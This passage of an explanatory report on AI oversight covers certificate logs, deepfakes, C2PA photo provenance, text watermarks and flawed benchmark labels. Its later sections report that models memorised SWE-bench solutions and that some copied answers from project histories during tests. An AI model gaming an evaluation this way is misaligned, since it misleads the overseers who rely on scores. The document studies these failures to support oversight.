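3. The site sends the timestamps to the browser along with its certificate. Chrome has refused new certificates without them since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now have similar rules.
4. The owners of web addresses, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

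A log is *append-only*, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The operator makes changes detectable by combining hashes in a tree. Suppose a log has four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, and then hashes those two into a single number, which the operator signs and publishes. Altering any certificate would change that number. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of D and the hash AB, and anyone who has C can use them to recompute the published number. Even for a billion certificates, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

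A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to its victims and another to everyone else. To catch this, people who check logs need to compare the signed numbers they receive. Requiring timestamps from more than one log also makes the deception harder.

The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but an attacker must either hide it, in which case browsers refuse it, or publish it where the victim can see it. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then a leading authority, had issued without permission during a test. Further investigations found many more improper certificates. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates in stages that ended in 2018, which gave honest customers time to switch that DigiNotar's customers had not had.

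However, somebody has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, and Microsoft's software accepted them. Cloudflare noticed them only in September 2025, after other people had pointed them out, and admitted that its own monitoring had failed. It found no evidence of misuse.

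### The same measures in AI oversight

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to answer questions about drug doses, and its pharmacists check the answers against a reference handbook. The handbook is an anchor in the broad sense, and the hospital could protect it much as engineers protect a key.

The hospital would limit the handbook's scope by writing down what it may be used to settle, such as standard adult doses of licensed drugs. Without that limit, a busy pharmacist might use the handbook to approve a dose for a newborn, just as a program might use a timestamp key to approve a website. Answers outside the scope would go to someone else.

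*Advance distribution.* A browser already has its root certificates before it contacts a site, so the site can't choose which roots the browser checks it against. The pharmacists should likewise have their copy of the reference before the AI system answers, stored where the system can't edit it. Searching the open web afterwards is riskier, because the page they find may come from the same generated text as the answer.

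*Planned replacement.* Handbooks go out of date, so the hospital could run a new edition beside the old one for a month and examine every answer on which they disagree. This is harder than replacing a root key, where the old key only has to confirm which key comes next. An old edition can't confirm that a changed dose is right, so a specialist has to settle each difference. The hospital should also measure the mistakes that reach patients instead of only asking wards whether they have updated, because such reports predicted trouble poorly in 2018.

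If the publisher recorded every change to the handbook in a public, append-only log, outsiders could see who altered a dose and when. A drug's manufacturer would have a reason to check the log for changes to its drug's entry, just as Google has a reason to check certificate logs for its own name. The hospital could also keep a private log of which entry the pharmacists used to approve each answer.

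*Revocation* requires the publisher to tell everyone who holds a copy that an entry is wrong. The hospital must then find the approvals that relied on that entry, which the second log makes possible. It also needs a substitute ready, or it will have to choose, as the Dutch government did, between continuing to use a compromised source and shutting down a service. Science is slow at this step; many papers with invented references remain uncorrected.

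### Authentic and false

The false certificate for Google had a valid signature from DigiNotar's key, even though the public key in the certificate didn't belong to Google. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed that exact text. The signer may be dishonest, careless or misinformed, and may not even be the key's rightful owner. The same limit applies to signed photographs and documents.

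For example, suppose a journal signs every article it publishes. The signature is strong evidence that an article appeared in the journal, since a forger couldn't produce it. But the journal also signs articles that contain invented references, so the signature is no evidence either way about whether an article's references are real (its likelihood ratio is 1). An overseer who took the signature as a mark of accuracy would accept all of the journal's mistakes.

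Signatures can still help an overseer judge accuracy indirectly, by showing which source's track record applies. In the earlier example of references of unknown origin, an overseer who used signatures to pick out the references from biomedical papers would raise the estimated chance that each one is real from about 72% to 99.7%. This works only because someone has measured the error rate in those papers. Without such a measurement, a signature identifies the source but doesn't show how reliable it is.

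Certificate Transparency also depends on domain owners checking the logs for false certificates. Google, for example, knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise a false one on sight, and it has a strong reason to look. Most factual claims, such as where a beetle lives or whether a drug causes headaches, have nobody in that position. A public log could show who added such a claim to an encyclopedia and when, but a reader would still have to consult the evidence to learn whether it is true.

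## Recordings, signatures and proof of origin

Recordings often settle disagreements about what happened. Suppose an insurer's AI system approves a claim because a photograph shows a dented car. An overseer who reviews the decision has to judge whether the photograph is real, and generative AI has made realistic photographs, voices and videos easy to fabricate. Philosophers disagree about how much this damages recordings as evidence. Camera makers and software companies have started to sign recordings so that viewers can trace where they came from.

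### Recordings as a check on testimony

A *deepfake* is a realistic recording fabricated or altered with machine learning. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) worries more that people will stop trusting genuine recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. Recordings support testimony in two ways, and Rini expects deepfakes to weaken both.

*Acute correction* occurs when a recording exposes a particular falsehood. In 1974 President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape from his own office of him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

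*Passive regulation* is the effect that a possible recording has on people before they speak. After Donald Trump fired James Comey as director of the FBI in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations, but a month later he said he had made none. Rini thinks the hint helped Comey because it reminded the public that Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes, had a strong reason to tell the truth.

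Deepfakes weaken acute correction because anyone caught on tape can call the tape a fake. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". The disputed recording may well be genuine. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke, and some of his opponents claimed it was a deepfake. Rini considers it unlikely that the video was fake, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

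Passive regulation weakens as a result. Suppose a politician would gain 3 points of support from a lie but lose 10 if a recording exposed it. If there is a 50% chance that someone is recording and a 90% chance that the public would believe the recording, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10, or 4.5 points, which is more than the gain. If the chance of belief drops to 50%, the expected loss is only 2.5 points, so the politician can expect to gain by lying, even though there are as many cameras as before.

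Rini considers passive regulation the more important of the two but supports this claim with examples rather than measurements, so it is hard to say how far honesty depends on passive regulation. The argument also applies mainly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. In a later interview with New Philosopher, Rini said that deepfakes had played little if any part in the 2020 US election.

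### How much a video tells a viewer

Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, sets out the definition of information that Fallis borrows from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when that thing is true than when it is false. The higher the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of the coral snake, which signal that the snake is venomous. If harmless snakes with similar stripes become common, an onlooker learns less from seeing the stripes, even though coral snakes are as venomous as before.

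Suppose a clear video turns up for 40% of real incidents of a certain kind and 1% of false allegations. A video is then strong evidence, because it is 40 times as likely to turn up if the incident was real. If people start to fabricate videos for 20% of false allegations, it is only about twice as likely. Examining the videos more closely may not help. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so.

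Fallis also points out that people who know about deepfakes may reject genuine videos. They would then hold fewer true beliefs even if no fake ever fooled them.

### Trust in the people behind the camera

Rini's argument assumes that recordings are a better kind of evidence than testimony. A painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, whereas a photograph is closer to seeing the subject oneself. Rini once saw an 1857 painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that looked wrong, and only a photograph showed that the painter had chosen an impossible viewpoint. Rini fears that deepfakes will make recordings only as reliable as the people who make them, as paintings are.

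Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that recordings never had this special status. Just as people who believe a thermometer rely on those who designed, calibrated and maintained it, people who believe a photograph rely on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures in which colleagues punish cheating. Deepfakes break the rules of that practice, but so do misleading cuts and old footage with a new caption. On this view, deepfakes make recordings somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence recordings are.

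The history of photography supports this view. William Mumler sold photographs of "spirits", made by exposing a plate more than once, and in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could still trust a photograph. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert pasted the heads of its members onto pictures of actors to depict atrocities. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and American newspapers routinely touched up their pictures in the 1880s and 1890s. Habgood-Coote credits the later improvement largely to journalists and photographers, who made "faker" an insult and truthfulness part of their professional identity, rather than to the cameras.

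Rini anticipates the objection that society survived altered photographs and so can survive deepfakes. One reply is that people could check a doubtful photograph against a video, which was much harder to fake. Another is that a forger can quickly make a deepfake to answer a challenge. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. Nobody could have faked both overnight, so the second video was strong extra evidence, but a second video may add almost nothing if one person can generate both.

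Habgood-Coote's account works best for recordings whose makers would suffer if caught faking them. A press photographer who publishes a fake may never work again, but someone who uploads a clip anonymously faces no such penalty. An anonymous clip used to be reasonable evidence mainly because a convincing fake took time, money and skill. Habgood-Coote wrote in 2023 that most deepfakes were still crude, but AI can now produce video that viewers can't tell from real footage, so the difficulty of faking a clip is now little reason to trust an anonymous one.

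A video becomes nearly useless as evidence if its likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2, so an overseer doesn't have to decide whether recordings have changed in kind or only in degree. In practice, the overseer needs to connect a recording to someone whose reliability is known, which is the purpose of signed provenance.

### How a signed photograph works

*Provenance* is the record of where a document or recording came from and how people changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for attaching a signed provenance record to a file. The record can state which camera took a picture, which software changed it and whether anyone used AI tools, as gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) explains. For a news photograph, it works as follows:

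1. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a record called a *manifest*. It can include the camera model, the time and the settings.
2. The camera adds a hash of the image to the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. A separate timestamp service may sign the time, so that nobody has to rely on the camera's clock.
4. An editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard. The software writes and signs a second manifest, which describes the crop, contains a hash of the new image and includes the first manifest.
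5. A reader's software checks the hash and the signatures, then follows the chain of certificates from each signer to an authority on a list of trust anchors.

C2PA runs a programme that tests products against its rules and publishes a list of authorities that may issue certificates to products that pass. But, as with web certificates, the maker of the reader's software chooses which list to use.

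The signature covers the file and the manifest, but the scene in front of the lens may still mislead. A photographer could point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated image. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the subject was three-dimensional, which would catch this trick but presumably not the toy boats of 1898, which were solid objects. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, similarly argue that provenance helps with accountability but leaves people to decide what to believe.

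### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, as part of a service meant to make images more credible. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The method was simple:

1. Horshack took a picture with a camera that had no signing feature.
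2. He moved the memory card to a signing Z6III and chose a mode that combines two exposures into one image.
3. He selected the stored picture as the first exposure.
4. He took the second exposure with the lens cap on. It was completely black, so the combined image was just the stored picture.
5. The camera signed the result, which then passed a public verification tool.

He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera's software used a genuine key to sign a false statement about where the image came from, without anyone breaking the encryption or stealing a key.

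Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their images as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their proof too. The suspension also didn't stop existing users from signing, because a camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. Anyone who wanted to keep making false signatures could do so by staying offline.

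Even revoking the certificates had little effect at first, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. With the setting on, the pug image failed the check. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Nikon couldn't fix this alone, since other people wrote the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make it check for revoked certificates automatically.

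Newer tools have had similar problems. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) describes a November 2026 update to a C2PA module for Drupal, a program for running websites. The update fixed several errors that could have made the module give the wrong verdict on a signed file, but left important limitations. An overseer who relies on signed photographs should test the checking software with files that should fail, including one with a revoked certificate.

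### Adoption in late 2026

Signing is spreading from news agencies to individual photographers. In May, Canon began to offer a C2PA system for two of its camera models to news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). In December, Sony opened its service to individual photographers, who need to buy a licence (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*). That version covers still photographs but not video, which Rini worries about most. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), and Apple has begun to take part in authenticity efforts.

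People first hoped the standard would help them spot fakes. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes a shift towards proving that genuine footage is genuine, with Ukraine's wartime public broadcaster as an example. An obstacle for Japanese broadcasters is that they can't carry the provenance record in their broadcast signal.

Most genuine photographs still have no signature, so a photograph's lack of one is only weak evidence that it is fake. If 5% of genuine photographs and no fakes have a valid signature, a missing signature lowers the probability that a photograph is genuine from 50% to 49%. If 95% of genuine photographs had one, a missing signature would lower the probability from 50% to 5%. In either case, a valid signature is strong evidence that a photograph is genuine, provided that signatures are hard to forge.

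Even if nearly every camera signed its pictures, some honest people would have reason to remove the record. Writing in Techdirt, Mike Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker captures footage of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it, so the file might reveal who she is. If overseers treated unsigned footage as fake, they would dismiss evidence from people who take serious risks to provide it. People can also lose the record by accident, for example by taking a screenshot.

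### Watermarks, authorship labels and old archives

Text rarely comes from a camera, so proving its origin requires other methods. Three apply to text, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Method | What it shows | How people remove or fake it | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA signature | A particular device or program signed this exact file | Screenshots remove it; faulty cameras can sign false records | Little, until most genuine files have one |
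| Text watermark | A particular model probably generated the words | Rewording removes it; a person can have the model copy out human text | Little, because many models don't add one |
| Authorship label | A publisher claims a certain degree of human involvement | The publisher can omit it or lie | Nothing, until labels are common |
| Dated archive copy | The text existed by a certain date | A dishonest archivist can backdate a file | Strong doubt about an item that claims to be older than the archive, and none about a newer one |

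#### Watermarks

A *watermark* in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but a program can detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one well-known method in 2023. In a simplified version, it works like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the previous word divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, one of them favoured.
2. The model leans slightly towards words in the favoured half.
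3. A detector with the same key repeats the division for each word of a text and counts the favoured ones.

If a person writes 200 words, about 100 should be favoured words just by chance. If the detector finds 140, the text almost certainly came from the model, since chance would produce a count that high less than once in 100 million texts. But if someone has another program reword the text and the count drops to 108, the test can't show that the text came from the model, because chance alone produces at least that many about one time in seven. Short texts are hard to test for the same reason.

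Anthropic was watermarking text from its models by August 2026 because of EU rules. Masnick objects that the same mark covers very different uses. If someone writing in a second language uses a model to correct the grammar of their own accurate report, the report will carry the same mark as an invented one. A watermark shows which tool produced the words but does not directly show whether they are true. An overseer can use it to avoid counting a model's text as independent confirmation of the same model's answer.

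#### Labels for human involvement

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that publishers label each page with one of four levels:

- *Level 0:* AI wrote the page and nobody reviewed it.
- *Level 1:* AI wrote it, and a human editor revised it and takes responsibility for its accuracy.
- *Level 2:* A person wrote it with help from AI.
- *Level 3:* A person wrote it without AI.

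AI agents would give more weight to higher levels. Publishers would sign the labels using an extension of C2PA and list each page's sources. If an agent traced a page's sources back and found only AI-generated pages, it would trust that page less. This could expose some of the text that isn't based on any observation, if publishers list their sources honestly.

Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher can lie about the level. They answer that a signature shows who lied, so an authority could revoke the publisher's key and remove trust from all its pages. But someone would first have to prove the lie, and AI text detectors are not reliable enough to do that for a single page. A publisher may not even know whether a freelance writer used AI.

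The ranking is questionable. The teenager who invented the Brazilian aardvark wrote without AI, so the hoax would have earned Level 3. A Level 1 page that an expert had checked against its sources would be a better reference. The most useful part of the scheme is probably the editor's responsibility at Level 1, which gives an overseer someone to hold to account for mistakes. A label naming the person who checked each claim would be more informative than one showing how much of the text AI wrote.

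#### Archives from before AI text was common

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so an overseer can read one as it stood in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. Libraries have older books and journals on paper. These copies can't contain text from later models, although some machine-written spam is older than ChatGPT. Their dates also have to be trustworthy. Printed copies held by several libraries are hard to backdate, and a published hash of a whole digital archive gives similar protection.

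Old catalogues are especially useful for checking old citations. In the earlier example of a deteriorating catalogue, the likelihood ratio of a match fell from 45 to 3. A match in a copy made before the deterioration still has a ratio of 45, but only for papers published before the copy was made. If an AI system cites a paper from 2015 and a thorough 2021 catalogue doesn't list it, the overseer has good reason to think the system invented the paper.

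An archive also preserves the errors of its time. Any copy of Wikipedia's coati article from between the hoax and its exposure may still contain the Brazilian aardvark. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield that linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and the journal retracted it in 2010. An archive from 2003 has the paper without the retraction. An overseer who uses an old archive to confirm that a paper exists should check a current list of retractions before relying on the paper's findings. That list could become polluted too, but it is much smaller than the literature and so easier to guard. Medical advice and laws also change when nobody has made a mistake, so an overseer needs a current source for those even if the archive is unpolluted.

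## Curated ground-truth datasets

An overseer who knows a document's source still has to find out how often that source is right. For an AI system, evaluators usually measure this with a ground-truth dataset, whose answers they treat as correct. The people who produce those answers make mistakes. A *gold set* is a small collection whose answers people have established with special care, often to check a larger and cheaper collection against it.

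### How people make a reference dataset

SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems repair software. Two accounts describe how people made it: OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the test. The work on a dataset like this usually has five steps:

1. *Choosing the items.* The designers of the original SWE-bench took problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the repair that each project had accepted.
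2. *Labelling them.* A label is the answer that counts as correct. In SWE-bench it is a set of automated checks. Some fail on the faulty software and pass once someone has repaired it, while others make sure that the repair breaks nothing else. A model has to pass all of them without seeing them.
3. *Settling disagreements.* In 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems for OpenAI, with three of them working separately on each. OpenAI kept 500 problems that seemed clear and fair. Other teams take a majority vote or send disputed items to a senior reviewer.
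4. *Auditing.* Other people recheck some or all of the finished items. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified only after everyone had used it for more than a year.
5. *Holding items back.* Designers may keep part of a test secret so that nobody can train a model on it. SWE-bench Verified was entirely public.

A majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. That gain disappears if all five copy their answers from the same chatbot.

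### What makes an answer correct

Evaluators may call an answer correct because of a fact, because experts agree on it, or because it follows a convention.

| What fixes the answer | Example | How someone could show that a label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Whether a cited paper exists | Find the paper, or search a complete catalogue without finding it |
| Expert agreement | Whether a software project should accept a proposed repair | Ask more qualified reviewers and find that most disagree with the label |
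| Convention | Whether to give an energy per mole or per gram | Point to the instructions that the label contradicts |

One item can involve more than one of these. For example, the task in one SWE-bench Verified problem was to make a program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. Whether the repaired program reads them is a fact. But the automated checks also required a new function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a working repair would fail if its author had chosen another name.

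A single label hides how much experts agreed on it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to sort excerpts from community conversations, some of them about COVID-19 vaccines, by theme. Agreement among the workers was low to moderate, although 13 or 14 out of 15 chose the same theme for the clearest excerpts. Excerpts were labeled with any theme that at least three of five workers chose. A theme with three votes therefore counts as much as one with five, and a model whose answer matches the other two workers' is marked wrong. An overseer who has the individual votes can score the contested items separately.

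### Wrong labels

Suppose every question in a test has two possible answers, and 5% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label and scores 95%. The test ranks it below a model that reproduces every label and scores 100%, even though that model answers only 95% of the questions correctly.

A score of 95% is also ambiguous. It could belong to the perfect model, or to one that matches every wrong label, gets another 5% of the questions wrong, and is therefore right only 90% of the time.

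Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged items whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions. The researchers showed flagged items to five workers each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule. Across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in a set of quick sketches. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag.

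The best-known of the ten is ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The workers rejected 2,916 of the 50,000 labels that Northcutt and colleagues examined, or about 6%. For 1,428 of those, just under half, most workers agreed on a replacement. For another 597, they thought both the old label and the suggested one applied, which conflicts with ImageNet's convention of one label per photograph. They chose neither label for 293 and reached no majority on 598. The corrections were fallible too, since even a label that all five workers supported was sometimes wrong.

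Larger models had not seen the test, but they matched its wrong labels more often than smaller models did and gave the corrected answer less often. The mistakes were systematic, so a model that learned the labellers' habits thoroughly enough could predict them. Correcting the labels left the ranking of the models unchanged, so in practice this did little harm. But Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled photographs increased by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

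All of these models are old, but label errors matter more as models improve. If a model scores 60% on a test with 3% wrong labels, nearly all of its failures are real mistakes, but if it scores 96%, wrong labels may account for most of its failures.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

Very hard tests are especially likely to contain wrong labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, accepting only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on them, and its experts then checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it reported that published research directly contradicted the official answer to 29% of these, give or take 3.7 points (quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last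 Exam chemistry/biology answers*). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the test. Keeping only the questions that models fail can greatly increase the share with wrong answers. Suppose specialists propose 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 30 of them. Models answer 90% of the other 970 correctly, so they fail 97. They also appear to fail the 30 with wrong answers, unless they make the same mistakes as the specialists. If the designers keep only the questions that the models appeared to fail, the test has 127 questions and 24% of them have wrong answers, compared with 3% of the original 1,000.

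Scale AI, which helped build the test, ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. That figure measures how often experts disagreed, and a different way of counting raised it to 25% for the same questions. FutureHouse instead checked whether answers conflicted with published papers, though an answer can do so and still be right. Scale AI had no reason to exaggerate the faults of its own test, so its 18% figure is hard to dismiss. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of vetted questions, which is the better choice for anyone who needs a gold set in these subjects.

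### Grading that rejects good answers

Graders can go wrong even when everyone knows what a good answer looks like. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the remaining failures. It picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

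- For 35.5% of the problems, the automated checks insisted on details such as the name get_annotation, and so rejected repairs that worked.
- For 18.8%, the checks covered features that the problem didn't mention. In one case the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, but the problem described only the third. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the checks for the other two.
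- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500, and some of the unaudited problems may be flawed too. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty and called that relatively low, but it now marks the test as "Flawed". Three developers had approved each of these problems in 2024, so having several reviewers did not prevent the errors.

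Automated checks can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four programmers to review repairs that had passed the checks. The programmers, who maintain the projects in question, would have rejected many of them. Their projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found that these were about as hard as the rest. The checks establish whether the software now behaves in certain ways, but a high score doesn't show that a repair is good enough to keep, which is a matter of expert agreement.

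Some graders stop working because the world changes. OSWorld tests whether AI systems can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use real websites. When those sites changed, the grader could no longer find the content it was meant to check, and scores on the browser tasks were 28% too low, according to the same forum post on Humanity's Last Exam.

#### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each one, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 of the tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and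 that review found 249 broken.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of all the tasks, which concluded that 15–24% were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers thought that the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agents and the researcher found this fault in only 4.1%. A benchmark with both unsolvable tasks and tasks that are too easy to pass can give a plausible total score even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

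### Answers in the training data

*Test contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model pass from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems but remembers the solutions to 30% of the problems in a test. It will score 72%, with 30% from memory and 42% from solving 60% of the remaining problems. An overseer who relied on that score would overestimate how well the model would do on new work.

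SWE-bench Verified was easy to contaminate because its problems, their fixes and the discussions about them were all on public websites. OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

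OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized. GPT-5 received each problem's description, accepted repair and checks, and had 15 turns to prompt a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another model rated how much new information came out and, in the strongest cases, confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce material from some problems. OpenAI's model wrote out a repair after seeing a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a repair when its prompt identified the problem only by number.

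OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorization from a score. A model may also benefit from material it cannot reproduce, so this kind of probing can detect contamination but cannot rule it out.

Models can also look up the answers during a test. Each project's later history contains the repairs, and a model may be able to read that history unless the evaluator removes it. Epoch AI deletes it and disconnects the model from the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the project histories.

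### Labellers who use AI

Human labels are less useful for checking a model if the labellers consult one themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers were already using language models for a summarising task.

More recent measurements of AI use differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using AI in at least one written answer. They could not confirm who had used it, and someone who only had a chatbot correct their grammar would count. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody. On Mechanical Turk they tried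 to prevent AI use by disabling copy and paste, and the quality of the answers got worse.

Another study found little sign of AI agents completing surveys by themselves on most platforms, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Mechanical Turk was again the exception, with 16% of responses flagged, but those responses showed such poor comprehension that they probably came from older, simpler bots. This is consistent with Xu and Malkin's findings, because they were counting people using chatbots.

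The participants in these studies were not labelling test sets. Workers who label items by clicking have less to gain from a chatbot than workers who must write a paragraph, but they also leave no typing to analyse. Inattention is a problem even without AI. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33.

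Sometimes dataset designers introduce AI themselves by asking people to review a model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 workers, some of whom saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions did not save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident and adopted many of them, which changed the final labels significantly. When the researchers evaluated the model against those labels, its measured performance went up.

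That rise could be genuine if the suggestions helped people notice themes they would have missed, but it could also come from people simply agreeing with the suggestions. The study can't distinguish the two because the answers depend on human judgment. The second possibility would be serious for an overseer. If labellers accept a model's answer without thought on 30% of the items, those items can't reveal any of its mistakes, and a true error rate of 10% would be measured as 7%. OpenAI avoided this problem in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro by having engineers form their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis.

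### Private test sets

Developers can't train a model on a test they have no access to. OpenAI now argues for tests that experts write from scratch and keep private, because any public source may already be in the training data. Weaker protections include passwords and *canary strings*, unusual sequences of characters that test designers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. A canary string works only if the developer looks for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

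A private portion can also reveal whether the public portion has leaked. Humanity's Last Exam has extra private questions for this purpose, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Suppose designers randomly divide a pool of questions into 1,000 public and 300 private ones, and a model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than six points, so the model has probably learned something about the public questions in particular.

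Secrecy does nothing to make the labels right, and it makes wrong ones harder to find. The audits by FutureHouse and OpenAI were possible because the auditors could read the questions and the answers. The labels of ImageNet's actual test set are not public, so Northcutt and colleagues had to examine a different part of the collection that researchers commonly use in its place. Anyone who relies on a private test has to trust its keeper on several points:

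- The labels are right, and the grading accepts every good answer.
- The keeper hasn't shown the questions to a favoured developer.
- The keeper reports every result, including embarrassing ones.
- Developers haven't saved the questions. A keeper usually has to send them to a developer's own computers to test its model, so even an honest keeper can lose control of them.

Some dataset maintainers also have an interest in the results. OpenAI builds tests and competes on them, although in this case it published evidence against a test it had created and evidence of contamination in its own model.

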